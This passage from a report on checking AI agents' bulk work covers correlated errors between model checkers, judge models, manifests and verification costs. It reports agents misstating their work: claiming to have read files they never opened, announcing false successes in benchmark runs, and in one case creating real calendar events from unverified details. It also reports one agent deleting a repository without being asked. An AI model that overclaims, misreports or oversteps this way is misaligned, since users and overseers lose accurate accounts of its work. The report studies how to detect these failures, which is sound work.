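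Smyth and colleagues also consider goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training could not distinguish the goal of finishing a task from the goal of claiming to have finished it. The difference would appear only when the work became long or tedious. This fits the observation that simpler folders didn't reliably produce overclaims. Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports that agents oversell their work and stop early mostly on harder or larger tasks. But specification gaming predicts the same pattern, because pretending saves a model more work on those tasks. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether false reports ever earned rewards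 in training.

How training assigns rewards may reinforce either tendency. Agents often receive a single score for a whole attempt, which can include hundreds of tool calls and a final message. If the attempt scores well, training reinforces everything in it, including a careless, unchecked sentence about coverage. Smyth and colleagues note that this favours overclaiming only if reports of incomplete work also earn high scores.

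Some false reports may have a simpler cause. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests that agents treat tool errors as minor because they appear as brief lines of text, with no clear instruction on how to respond. That explanation is plausible for a broken file reader but can't explain overclaims in reviews where the tools worked. An agent may also lose track of what it has read, which could explain why one Opus 5 run touched 175 of 221 files and claimed to have read all of them. The Sonnet 5 run that opened one proof and claimed 240 is much harder to explain that way. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the conversation for 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports they found.

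Smyth and colleagues did not test any of these explanations experimentally. A developer could test the grader's effect by training two copies of a model on the same long reviews, one with a grader that reads only the final report and one with a grader that also checks the report against the tool log. If the first copy overclaimed more often on new tasks, that would be good evidence that the grader caused the difference.

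## How independent the checker needs to be

Agents misreport their coverage often enough that something besides the final message has to confirm it. Accountants would have someone else do the check, but it is less clear what counts as someone else when the worker and the checker may both be language models. A checker can differ from the worker in its judgement, the evidence it reads and the manifest it starts from. The table shows six arrangements, roughly from least to most independent.

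| Checker | What it shares with the worker | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent in the same context | The model, the conversation and usually the manifest | An invoice it doesn't know it skipped |
| The same model in a fresh context | The model's blind spots and any files the worker passes on | An invoice that this model tends to misread |
| A different model | Some blind spots, and the evidence if it reads the same transcript | A false claim that looks plausible in the transcript |
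| Code that reads records the agent wrote | The agent's account of its work | An invoice marked "done" but never posted |
| Code that compares the system of record with a manifest fixed beforehand | The manifest | An invoice that isn't on the manifest |
| A person with an outside source | Little, unless the source came from the agent | An invoice missing from that source too, or one the person overlooks |

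The order is only approximate, because good evidence can matter more than a separate judge. An agent that checks its own work by querying the accounting system by invoice number can find gaps that a different model can't find by reading the transcript.

### Why shared errors matter

A second check is most useful when it fails on different items from the first. Suppose the worker overlooks an item with probability p, the checker overlooks it with probability q, and r is the correlation between their errors. The probability that both overlook it is

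pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is the probability that the worker and the checker both overlook an item if their errors are unrelated. The second adds the items that both tend to overlook, such as a blurred scan that neither can read. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If the worker and the checker each score 1 for an item they overlook and 0 for any other, r is the covariance of the two scores, P(both) − pq, divided by the product of their standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)). Solving for P(both) gives the formula.

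Suppose the worker and the checker each overlook 10% of 480 invoices, a high rate chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The worker skips 48 on average.

| Correlation r | Both overlook | Of the 48 skipped invoices, the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5 |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 14 |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 29 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 31 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 48 |

If the correlation between the worker's and the checker's errors is r = 0.6, a checker that seems 90% reliable catches only about a third of the worker's omissions. Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If the worker and the checker each overlook 1% of items, the share that both overlook is 0.01% at r = 0 but about 0.6% at r = 0.6, or 60 times as many.

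If q is zero, both terms are zero and r has no effect. For exact code that compares two lists of invoice numbers, q is close to zero for every number on the manifest. As long as the code is correct and its inputs are sound, it makes little difference whether the worker or someone else runs it. Correlation matters mainly when the checker is another model that has to use judgement.

### How alike the errors of language models are

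In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

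More recent models show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that when models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

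Those percentages describe which wrong answer models give, whereas r in the formula depends on whether they go wrong on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models to choose the better of two responses and comparing the choices with trusted labels. The average error correlation was 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of the three was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

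Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). By this measure, the three frontier judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Frontier judges from different providers had an average pairwise correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models.

A frontier judge paired with a small open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were wrong about a third of the time. By the formula, if a worker overlooks 10% of items, a checker with the same error rate and a correlation of 0.42 leaves 4.8% of items overlooked by both. A checker that overlooks 34%, with a correlation of 0.07, leaves 4.4%. The weaker checker would catch about as many of the worker's omissions, but it would probably also raise many more false alarms.

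These correlations come from judgements of response quality, so they aren't estimates for skipped invoices. The correlation for omissions could well be higher. All eight judge designs that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes were much worse at detecting missing content than altered content, which suggests that models share this weakness.

A second model can be a useful checker even if it shares some of the first model's errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits an old idea in software engineering, having several teams write the same program and accepting the majority's output. With programs from 23 models, the failures clustered in a few kinds of bug that recurred across implementations, but groups of programs were still more reliable on average than single ones. A second checker is therefore worth having, but agreement between two checkers is weaker evidence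 than it would be if their errors were independent.

### A fresh context and a different model

The easiest way to make a checker independent is to have the same model check the work in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code patches and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a checker ranks a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Models that rated a patch in a new context scored 0.99. The score fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn.

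The benefit is less clear for missing content. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session. Song first reported that the fresh session was clearly better than the single review, but withdrew that claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. Both methods missed most omissions, with the fresh session catching 19% and the original session 20%. This is a small study by one author, but it fits the earlier evidence that finding omissions requires a list to check against.

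A model that checks its own work in a fresh context still has the same blind spots. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small vision models answer questions about medical images, then judge the saved answers in new contexts with no sign of who had written them. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The researchers also had each model judge the others' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

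When the first answer was wrong and the model solved the problem again without seeing it, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. A narrower question worked better. The researchers reduced the disagreement between two possible answers to one visible detail, then had the model look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The models were small and medical images are hard to read, so these rates probably don't carry over to invoices. Still, it may be better to ask a checker whether invoice 213 has a posting than to ask it to process the batch again or say whether the work looks complete.

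Evidence from reasoning tasks favours using a different model as the checker. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers on nine benchmarks. It measured how much more accurate the answers accepted by the checker were than the solver's answers overall. The gain was smallest when models checked themselves and largest when the checker came from a different model family. It shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, which fits the finding by Hossain and colleagues that choosing a model from a different company is not enough to make a checker independent.

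A judge can also favour models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a test with known answers.

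Labels naming the author can affect scores too. All ten judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) rated work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Without labels, most of the judges' apparent preference for their own work disappeared once the researchers excluded two weak judges. Khullar and colleagues found that stating authorship had little effect by itself, so the size of this bias may depend on the task, but leaving the author's name off does no harm in either case.

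### Judges that read the transcript

A judge model can be independent of the worker and still see only the worker's transcript. Advani (2026) tested whether such judges can detect false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Most of the data came from 9,876 published runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Wang and colleagues also used. In those runs, eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company.

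The benchmark checks each run by comparing the final state of the environment with the required one, and 1,730 runs failed this check. Advani sorted these by phrases in the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" marked an honest failure. People labelled 200 of these runs, and their labels matched the phrase-based ones in 91.5% of cases.

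| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the retail figure as 48%. All these figures are shares of failed runs. Of all 9,876 runs, including successful ones, 616 (6.2%) were false successes. The rate among failures varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to justify a claim of completion without verifying it.

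The simulated customer could independently verify the state of the environment in the telecom domain, but not in the other two, where only the agent could change that state. This could mean that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can test them, but Advani doesn't present the difference as causal. Telecom was the only domain with an independent check, it had just 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways. For example, its tasks may have ended more often in a transfer to a human, which the labels count as an honest failure.

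Advani then gave five judge models a sample of 295 runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random genuine success. The best score from any combination of judge and prompt was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it read runs without the closing message. Giving the judges the benchmark's full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help. Sonnet scored 0.63 with it, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored about 0.53.

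The judges seemed to rely on the agent's tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent confidently claimed completion than when it admitted failure, whatever the actual outcome.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and word pairs, and learn from labelled runs which ones accompany false success. One scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data. Reviewing the 10% of runs that this classifier rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, while reviewing the best judge's top 10% would catch 13%. About half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

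That comparison favours the classifiers, because they had been trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the judges had not. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, their average fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own work, and it could label them only by checking the system of record.

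Advani's highest score on tasks outside the training data, 0.95, comes from AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents operate personal apps and then write "success" or "fail" to a database. The kinds of agent that sometimes wrote "fail" wrote "success" in 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs. A classifier that read only the sequence of calls achieved the 0.95, while the best judge scored 0.54.

These AppWorld scores are hard to interpret because the set contained no successful runs. The classifier only had to separate failures the agent reported as successes from those it reported as failures, a distinction the status field already records. A judge that correctly rated every run a failure would have scored about 0.5. AppWorld is good evidence that false success is common in more than one setting, but we can't learn much from it about how to detect false success.

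All five judges also predate the newest models, and later evidence is more encouraging. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page it hadn't captured. The agent then created two real calendar events from the unverified details and told the user the booking was complete. A judge model that read an agent's tool calls could generally identify tasks the agent had claimed to do but hadn't done. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, also caught most of the unfaithful claims in coding reports. These studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't provide a replacement for the 0.65 figure, but they are a reason not to treat it as a limit on current judges.

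A better judge still can't find errors that don't appear in the transcript, such as a posting the database lost after the tool returned "success".

### Reading the result itself

Code that queries the accounting system would show that the posting is missing. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared this kind of check with a judge model on 120 desktop tasks that people had also graded. The code matched the human verdicts more closely, especially in applications that rely on a terminal, where the judge had access to only part of the output. In the paper's example, an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. The difference is tiny on screen, but code that reads the cells can easily detect it.

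A code check loses its advantage if it reads only what the agent wrote about its work. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten fixes that agents had recorded in an audit log, and 40% of the claims about code changes failed. Ten claims are too few to estimate a general rate. The log looked like independent evidence, but it contained only the agents' own reports. Records are stronger evidence when the agent can't alter them.

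Models are still useful for questions that code can't settle. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues used code to measure coverage and a judge model only to classify the reports. Similarly, in an invoice check, code could find the seven invoices with a recorded rejection and no posting, and a different model could read each one and assess whether the stated reason was true. A mistake by that model would affect one rejection but not the count of missing invoices.

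### Who writes the manifest

An exact comparison between the accounting system and the manifest can still miss invoices if the agent built the manifest from a truncated search. Suppose a mailbox holds 480 invoices, but the agent's search tool returns only the first 400. The agent saves those 400 invoice numbers as the manifest and posts every one. Code that queries the accounting system finds all 400, and a second model checking against the same manifest also finds none missing. The other 80 invoices remain unposted, and both checks are certain to miss them, however accurate the comparison is, because they rely on the agent's incomplete manifest.

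Tool results are often incomplete when they reach a model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined 720 runs of a deployed harness, which cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results. The harness kept only the first 6,000 characters of each result it cut, and every one was left malformed. Across 742 calls, one field in the cut results reached the model 4.7% of the time and another 99.3%. A result from real use had 128 records and 33,370 characters, more than five times the limit. These figures describe one harness, but any harness that trims long results can shorten a list through no fault of the agent.

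Agents may not fetch the rest of a truncated result. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) studied logs of coding agents whose tools returned long results in parts. The agents could ask for the next part, but in all the recorded sessions they never did, and went straight on to their next step. This matters more for a manifest, which needs every part, than for finding one relevant file, which may well be in the first part.

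A harness that builds the manifest in code can avoid this by requesting pages until there are no more and saving the full list without passing it through the model's context. If the agent has to do the searching, the harness can at least record whether each query had more results and keep the manifest open until the agent has read every page.

The mail server's count would show that 80 are missing before any posting begins, and it also guards against an empty manifest. A list that ends at exactly 100 or 1,000 entries is also worth checking, because limits are often round numbers.

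The count has to come from a different query, however. If the search covers only PDF attachments, it will miss invoices that suppliers sent as photographs, and a count from the same search will match because it misses them too. Fixing the manifest in advance prevents the agent from shortening it later, but the person who fixes it can make this mistake as easily as an agent can.

Finding that error requires a source that doesn't depend on the search, such as a supplier's monthly statement. The statement may arrive weeks later, but it would list the photographed invoice whatever filter the agent or harness used to search the mailbox.

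## What each arrangement costs

Matching invoices against a supplier's statement line by line takes someone's time. Whether it is worth doing depends on how long it takes and how much damage a missed invoice would do.

Checking has four costs: building the check, running it, investigating its alarms, and the losses from omissions it misses. The expected cost per batch is

S/n + R + aI + pL

Here S is the cost of building the check, n is the number of batches that will use it, and R is the cost of running it once. The check raises an alarm with probability a, and each alarm costs I to investigate. The check misses an omission with probability p, which then causes a loss of L. Most of the cost of a harness check is in building it (S), while most of the cost of a user's check is in running it (R). An agent's script costs little to build or run, but it is likely to miss more omissions, so its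 main cost is pL.

### When a harness check pays for itself

Suppose a harness check takes an engineer 4 hours to build and replaces a check that takes the user 30 minutes per batch. It breaks even after 240 / 30 = 8 batches, or eight months for a monthly job. If the engineer also spends an average of 10 minutes per batch keeping the check in step with the accounting system, it saves only 20 minutes per batch and breaks even after 12. If the engineer's time also costs twice as much as the user's, it breaks even after 48 batches, or four years.

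An agent could build the check instead. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates checks for agents' tasks, used 97.0 million prompt tokens and 2.5 million generated tokens on 58 tasks. That is about 1.7 million prompt tokens and 43,000 generated tokens per task. Someone would still have to test each check before relying on it.

The break-even point is based only on time. The next example also includes losses, and all its figures are assumptions. Everyone's time costs €60 an hour, and one batch in ten contains an omission before anyone checks. Under every arrangement, 10% of batches trigger an alarm, and each alarm costs €20 to investigate.

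| Assumption | Agent runs a script | Harness runs fixed code | User checks by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the check | €0 | €240 | €0 |
| Running it, per batch | €1 | €0 | €30 |
| Investigating alarms, per batch | €2 | €2 | €2 |
| Share of omissions caught | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Chance that an omission escapes | 3% | 0.5% | 2% |

This table gives the cheapest arrangement and its expected cost per batch, including the expected loss.

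| Number of batches | Omission costs €100 | Omission costs €1,000 | Omission costs €10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent, €6 | Agent, €33 | User, €232 |
| 12 | Agent, €6 | Harness, €27 | Harness, €72 |
| 100 | Harness, €5 | Harness, €9 | Harness, €54 |

For a one-off job, the agent's script is cheapest until an omission costs about €2,900, when the user's half hour becomes worth spending. An omission in renaming 300 photographs would cost far less than that. Above €14,000, the harness check would be cheapest even for a single batch, although a 95% catch rate is optimistic for code that has never run before. For 12 batches, the harness check becomes cheaper than the agent's script when an omission costs about €760.

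The result also depends on how often agents skip items. If half of all batches contained an omission, having the user reconcile the work would be the cheapest choice for a one-off job with €1,000 at stake.

### Tokens and time for a verification pass

Comparing two lists with code costs almost nothing to run, but having a model check the work costs more. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools that look for false citations, estimates that checking an entry with a model costs about a hundred times as much as checking it with fixed rules. Letting the model use tools multiplied the cost by another two to five without a proportional gain.

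*HALLMARK* also found that false alarms limit where a model check is worthwhile. A model that wrongly flagged 2% of the 475 invoices that do have an outcome would raise nine or ten false alarms alongside the five real omissions. Investigations can also be slow. Resolving a challenged claim took 12.71 recorded minutes on average in the coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding verification to coding agents. It tested seven models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and on fixes to real software from SWE-bench Verified. Costs below are multiples of the cost without added verification, and gains are percentage-point increases in the share of tasks solved.

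| Design | Terminal-Bench: cost | Terminal-Bench: gain | SWE-bench: cost | SWE-bench: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to verify | 1.08 | 3.3 | 0.94 | 3.9 |
| Rejecting the agent's attempt to finish | 1.60–1.76 | 2.1–6.0 | 1.48–1.56 | 4.1–6.2 |
| Review by a separate critic model | 1.13–1.25 | 5.9–9.5 | 1.00–1.04 | 3.9–6.6 |

The critic worked in a fresh context, could run its own checks in the agent's workspace and reported problems for the agent to fix. It improved results more for the resources used than rejection, which only told the agent to keep working. A completion gate that lists five missing invoice numbers gives more specific feedback, so it may use fewer resources than rejection did in this study. Alibaba researchers co-wrote the study, which includes Alibaba's own Qwen models, but automatic graders scored these tasks.

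The multiples can be far higher when the original work costs little. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured common verification methods, such as self-critique, debate and judge models, on single outputs. One verifier could increase latency by up to 28.9 times and cost by up to 53.2 times. More expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some reduced accuracy. On most task types, the verifiers usually left the output unchanged.

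*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) studied a task closer to bulk work, matching passages of classical texts with their translations. An agent cost 1.8 times as much as a single model call, and adding an audit raised this to 5.2 times. The median text took 56 seconds with the single call, 80 with the agent and 135 with the audit. On passages prepared in advance, the study did not establish that the audit improved the results. On whole published documents, both the agent and the audit recovered much more of the text.

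Companies can reduce these costs by using a model only where cheaper checks are inconclusive. In *LatentSift* (2026), one verifier call on a coding agent's run averaged 23,000 to 52,000 tokens, depending on the agent. Filtering out weak candidates first cut the total for a task from about 600,000 tokens to 305,000. In the invoice job, a company would use a model only for the seven rejections.

Some developers claim that verification saves money overall. According to *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), a supervising agent added 37% to the running time but reduced total token use by 36% by cutting unnecessary work. Ro and colleagues report that their system, Sherlock, reduced verification costs by 26% compared with a search-based method. Both results come from the systems' own developers, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be.

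### One worker for each item

A harness can also try to prevent omissions by giving each invoice to a new worker. This seems wasteful because every worker has to read the same instructions, but one long session has a larger cost. As *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) explains, a single agent rereads its whole conversation at every turn. If each of N invoices adds t tokens and takes one model call, the model reads

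t(1 + 2 + … + N) = tN(N + 1)/2

tokens in total. For 480 invoices of 1,000 tokens each, that is about 115 million. Four subagents with 120 invoices each would read 29 million. With 3,000 tokens of instructions per worker, 480 separate workers would read only 1.9 million.

Actual bills are lower than this suggests, because harnesses condense long conversations and providers charge less for cached text. Even so, the 427 agent runs recorded in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 122.1 million new tokens and reread more than 4 billion from the cache. When a spending limit stopped 29 of these runs, the agent in charge checked its journals and restarted only the unfinished items, so a per-item record can save money as well as reveal gaps.

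Another option is to put several items in one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, had eight models classify 3,962 tweets in batches of different sizes. Batches of 100 reduced token costs by more than 80%, and six of the models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. At 250 or more, two small GPT-5 models lost 27 to 36 points and often returned output that the software couldn't read. Invoices may need smaller batches because they are longer than tweets. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found a lower limit for three Qwen3 models, which stayed accurate only in batches of fewer than 16 news items or 8 maths problems.

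Caching removes much of the reason to risk batching items. *Judged in Company* (2026) gives formulas for the input cost per item. With 3,000 tokens of instructions, 1,000 tokens per invoice and cached text at an assumed tenth of the usual price, a separate call for each invoice costs as much as 1,300 full-price tokens. Without caching, a separate call would cost 4,000, and a batch of 25 would cost 1,120 per invoice. The paper also found that a model's verdict on an item changes with the other items in the batch. The majority verdict across fifteen different batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8.4–17.8% of cases.

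Separate workers can become expensive if they have to coordinate. In *RoboTeam* (2026), where agents control groups of robot arms, teams of agents were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as a single agent on the median task but used more tokens, largely because they exchanged hundreds of messages. Workers that each post one invoice need little coordination. Putting the loop in code also saves tokens. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), an agent that did this used 35% fewer tokens on tasks with 100 records than one that worked through the loop step by step.

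### Human review as output grows

Users will find it harder to spare the half hour in the example as agents take on more work. Software companies already have this problem with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

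The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, which is the time-consuming part of review, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision, after adjustment for author, month and size.

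The company's rate of reverted changes stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, and nobody would revert a change because of an omission they hadn't noticed. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, where developers chose when to adopt the tools.

Other evidence on human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no outside review or comment. Full review takes time even without agents. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google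 figure that authors spend about 60 minutes of active attention on each change during review, and argues that requiring people to read every line would limit agents' output to human reading speed.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost and that mandatory human review only appears to provide assurance. The fall in written comments supports the concern about human review, but it doesn't show that agents catch what people miss.

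In the invoice job, checking four batches a month takes the clerk two hours, and checking eight would take four hours. If the clerk responds as those reviewers did, R stays low but p rises. A harness check avoids most of this because the clerk looks only at batches that the check flags.

### Whether a cheap self-check makes users check less

An agent's script can be worth running even if it is unreliable. In the example, it costs €3 per batch, including alarms, and reduces the chance of an undetected omission from 10% to 3%, so it pays for itself if such an omission costs more than about €43.

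Zhang and colleagues found that a simple instruction to verify produced gains on average and added at most 8% to the average cost, which supports this argument. One agent had checked its files and their row counts but missed a formatting requirement, and the instruction led it to find and fix the error. The gains varied by model, though, and checking sometimes did harm. Another agent deleted a repository to prepare for a further test and failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

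Agents also leave useful results unused. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), at least 14.3% of coding agents' failures involved a test that the agent's own output had already shown to be failing. The agents could have found these problems without running another check.

When the agent's self-check passes, the user may check less carefully. Suppose 10% of batches have an omission and the user alone catches 80% of them, so omissions escape in 2% of batches. If the agent's script catches 70% and the user checks as carefully as before, only 0.6% escape, provided their errors are independent. If the user stops checking, 3% escape, which is worse than having no self-check. The combination catches more than the user alone as long as the user finds more than a third of what the script misses.

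The review data from He and colleagues are consistent with this objection. Human review declined as automated review grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, and the researchers conclude that automated review was partly a replacement. But the growing workload could have reduced human review even without automated reviewers, so the study can't show that passing checks made people less careful. An experiment could test this by showing a passing self-check to a random half of users and comparing how many omissions each group finds.

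## Where coding agents put the check

Few people will build a check for a single job, so the checks their tools already provide matter a lot. Developers often give coding agents bulk tasks, such as auditing every package in a repository or replacing an outdated function wherever it occurs. OpenAI's Codex has a tool for such tasks that accounts for every row of a list. Anthropic's Claude Code instead lets users add their own checks, which run when the agent tries to stop.

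### A worker for every row

Codex's `spawn_agents_on_csv` tool starts a separate worker for each row of a CSV file. In an example from OpenAI's *Subagents*, the user asks the main agent to create a CSV file with one row per front-end component, giving its path and owner, and then to call the tool. Codex inserts the path and owner into each worker's instructions. The worker reviews its component and must report its findings by calling another tool, `report_agent_job_result`, exactly once. If a worker exits without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error. When the whole batch has finished, Codex exports a new CSV file.

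Codex creates each row before its worker starts, so a worker that gives up leaves an error, whereas the skipped invoice in the earlier example left no record. Codex also limits each worker to 30 minutes by default and stores the job's state in a database, so the export doesn't depend on the main agent keeping track of several hundred reviews.

*Agent jobs (spawn_agents_on_csv) + progress UI (#10935)*, the code change that introduced the tool in February 2026, shows that the developers moved control from the model into code. After reviewers objected to complex job controls and unpredictable monitoring, the developers removed the separate tools for running, resuming, monitoring and exporting a job. A job now starts as soon as the agent calls the tool and exports its results automatically if it succeeds.

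The same change includes a demonstration in which the agent creates a file of 30 rows named item-01 to item-30. Each worker waits about a second and returns a score of 1. If all goes well, the export has 30 finished rows, although the names don't refer to anything real. This was only a test of the progress display, but it shows that the guarantee is limited to giving every row an outcome, and that a good outcome means only that a worker reported something.

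Vaughan (2026) explains in *CSV Batch Processing with spawn_agents_on_csv* that Codex fills in the export's status and last-error columns, and the worker supplies the result. The harness therefore records whether a worker reported, but the worker decides what to report about its own work.

Suppose a repository has 240 components, but the main agent looks in only one of the two folders that hold them and writes a CSV file with 220 rows. The batch could then end like this:

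| What happened | Components | What the export contains |
|---|---|---|
| The worker read the component and reported | 215 | A result |
| The worker reported without opening the component | 2 | A result |
| The worker exited without reporting | 3 | An error |
| The main agent left the component off the list | 20 | Nothing |

Reviews cover 215 of the 240 components, or 89.6%. The export appears to show 98.6% coverage because it has 217 results in 220 rows. Codex has flagged three of the 25 components that nobody reviewed.

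The user can prevent the largest of these gaps by supplying the CSV file, since the tool accepts any path. `git ls-files` lists every file under version control, so a short script can build the CSV from its output without relying on the agent's search. The user still has to choose which folders and file types count as components. Using each file's path as the row's identifier, as OpenAI's example does, makes it easy to compare the export with the repository.

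The two invented reviews are harder to catch. A user can require results in a fixed format, and OpenAI's example requires text for the path, risk, summary and follow-up, but a worker that never opened the component can still fill in all four fields. As with the invoice statuses, an extra field would let an honest worker list the files it couldn't open. Detecting a false report would require the log of tool calls.

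The documented workflow doesn't stop the main agent from reporting that every component has been reviewed when three rows contain errors. To check, the user has to open the export or have a script count its errors and compare its paths with the manifest.

### How available the CSV tool is

OpenAI included the tool in Codex version 0.105.0, according to changelogs-info, a site that collects release notes. Subagents became generally available a few weeks later, according to Willison's *16th March 2026* (2026). By June, they were on by default, but Codex started them only when a user asked. OpenAI's *Multi-agents*, an earlier edition of the documentation, describes a version in which users enabled the feature and Codex then decided when to use it.

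The CSV tool has remained less settled than ordinary subagents. In June, OpenAI still called it experimental and warned that it might change. It's also unclear whether users have to switch it on. *Codex CLI Multi-Agent v2* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a setting for this, `enable_fanout = true`, but a month later Vaughan described the tool as on by default.

In July, users in an OpenAI forum thread, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, reported that some newer models used a second version of the subagent system. One said that the command for inspecting subagents no longer worked with it. Another said that new sessions still used the second version after they had switched it off and Codex listed it as disabled. None of them mentioned the CSV tool. Codex had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026),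 so it would be sensible to try the tool on a few rows before planning a large job around it.

### Ordinary subagents

Without the CSV tool, a Codex user can ask for several subagents. Codex waits for all the requested results and returns a single combined response. The main agent therefore gets a result from each subagent, but a subagent assigned 60 components can still skip five. If a subagent in an unattended run needs approval for an action, the action fails and Codex passes the error to the parent workflow. The user may then learn of the failure only if the main agent reports it, and in OverclaimBench, agents that had used subagents rarely disclosed the gaps in their reviews.

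Users can at least state how much output they expect. In a library data exercise in Duke University's *Multi-Agent Workflows*, the prompt lets the main agent divide the work but specifies five output files, one for the first analysis and two for each of the others. The user can check the results against that number, as an accountant would use a control total. Five files are easy to count by eye, but checking 240 outputs requires a list of names and a script.

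Other coding tools also let agents delegate. Willison links to documentation on subagents for Cursor, Visual Studio Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode, and to an experimental version in Google's Gemini CLI.

### Hooks that can stop an agent from finishing

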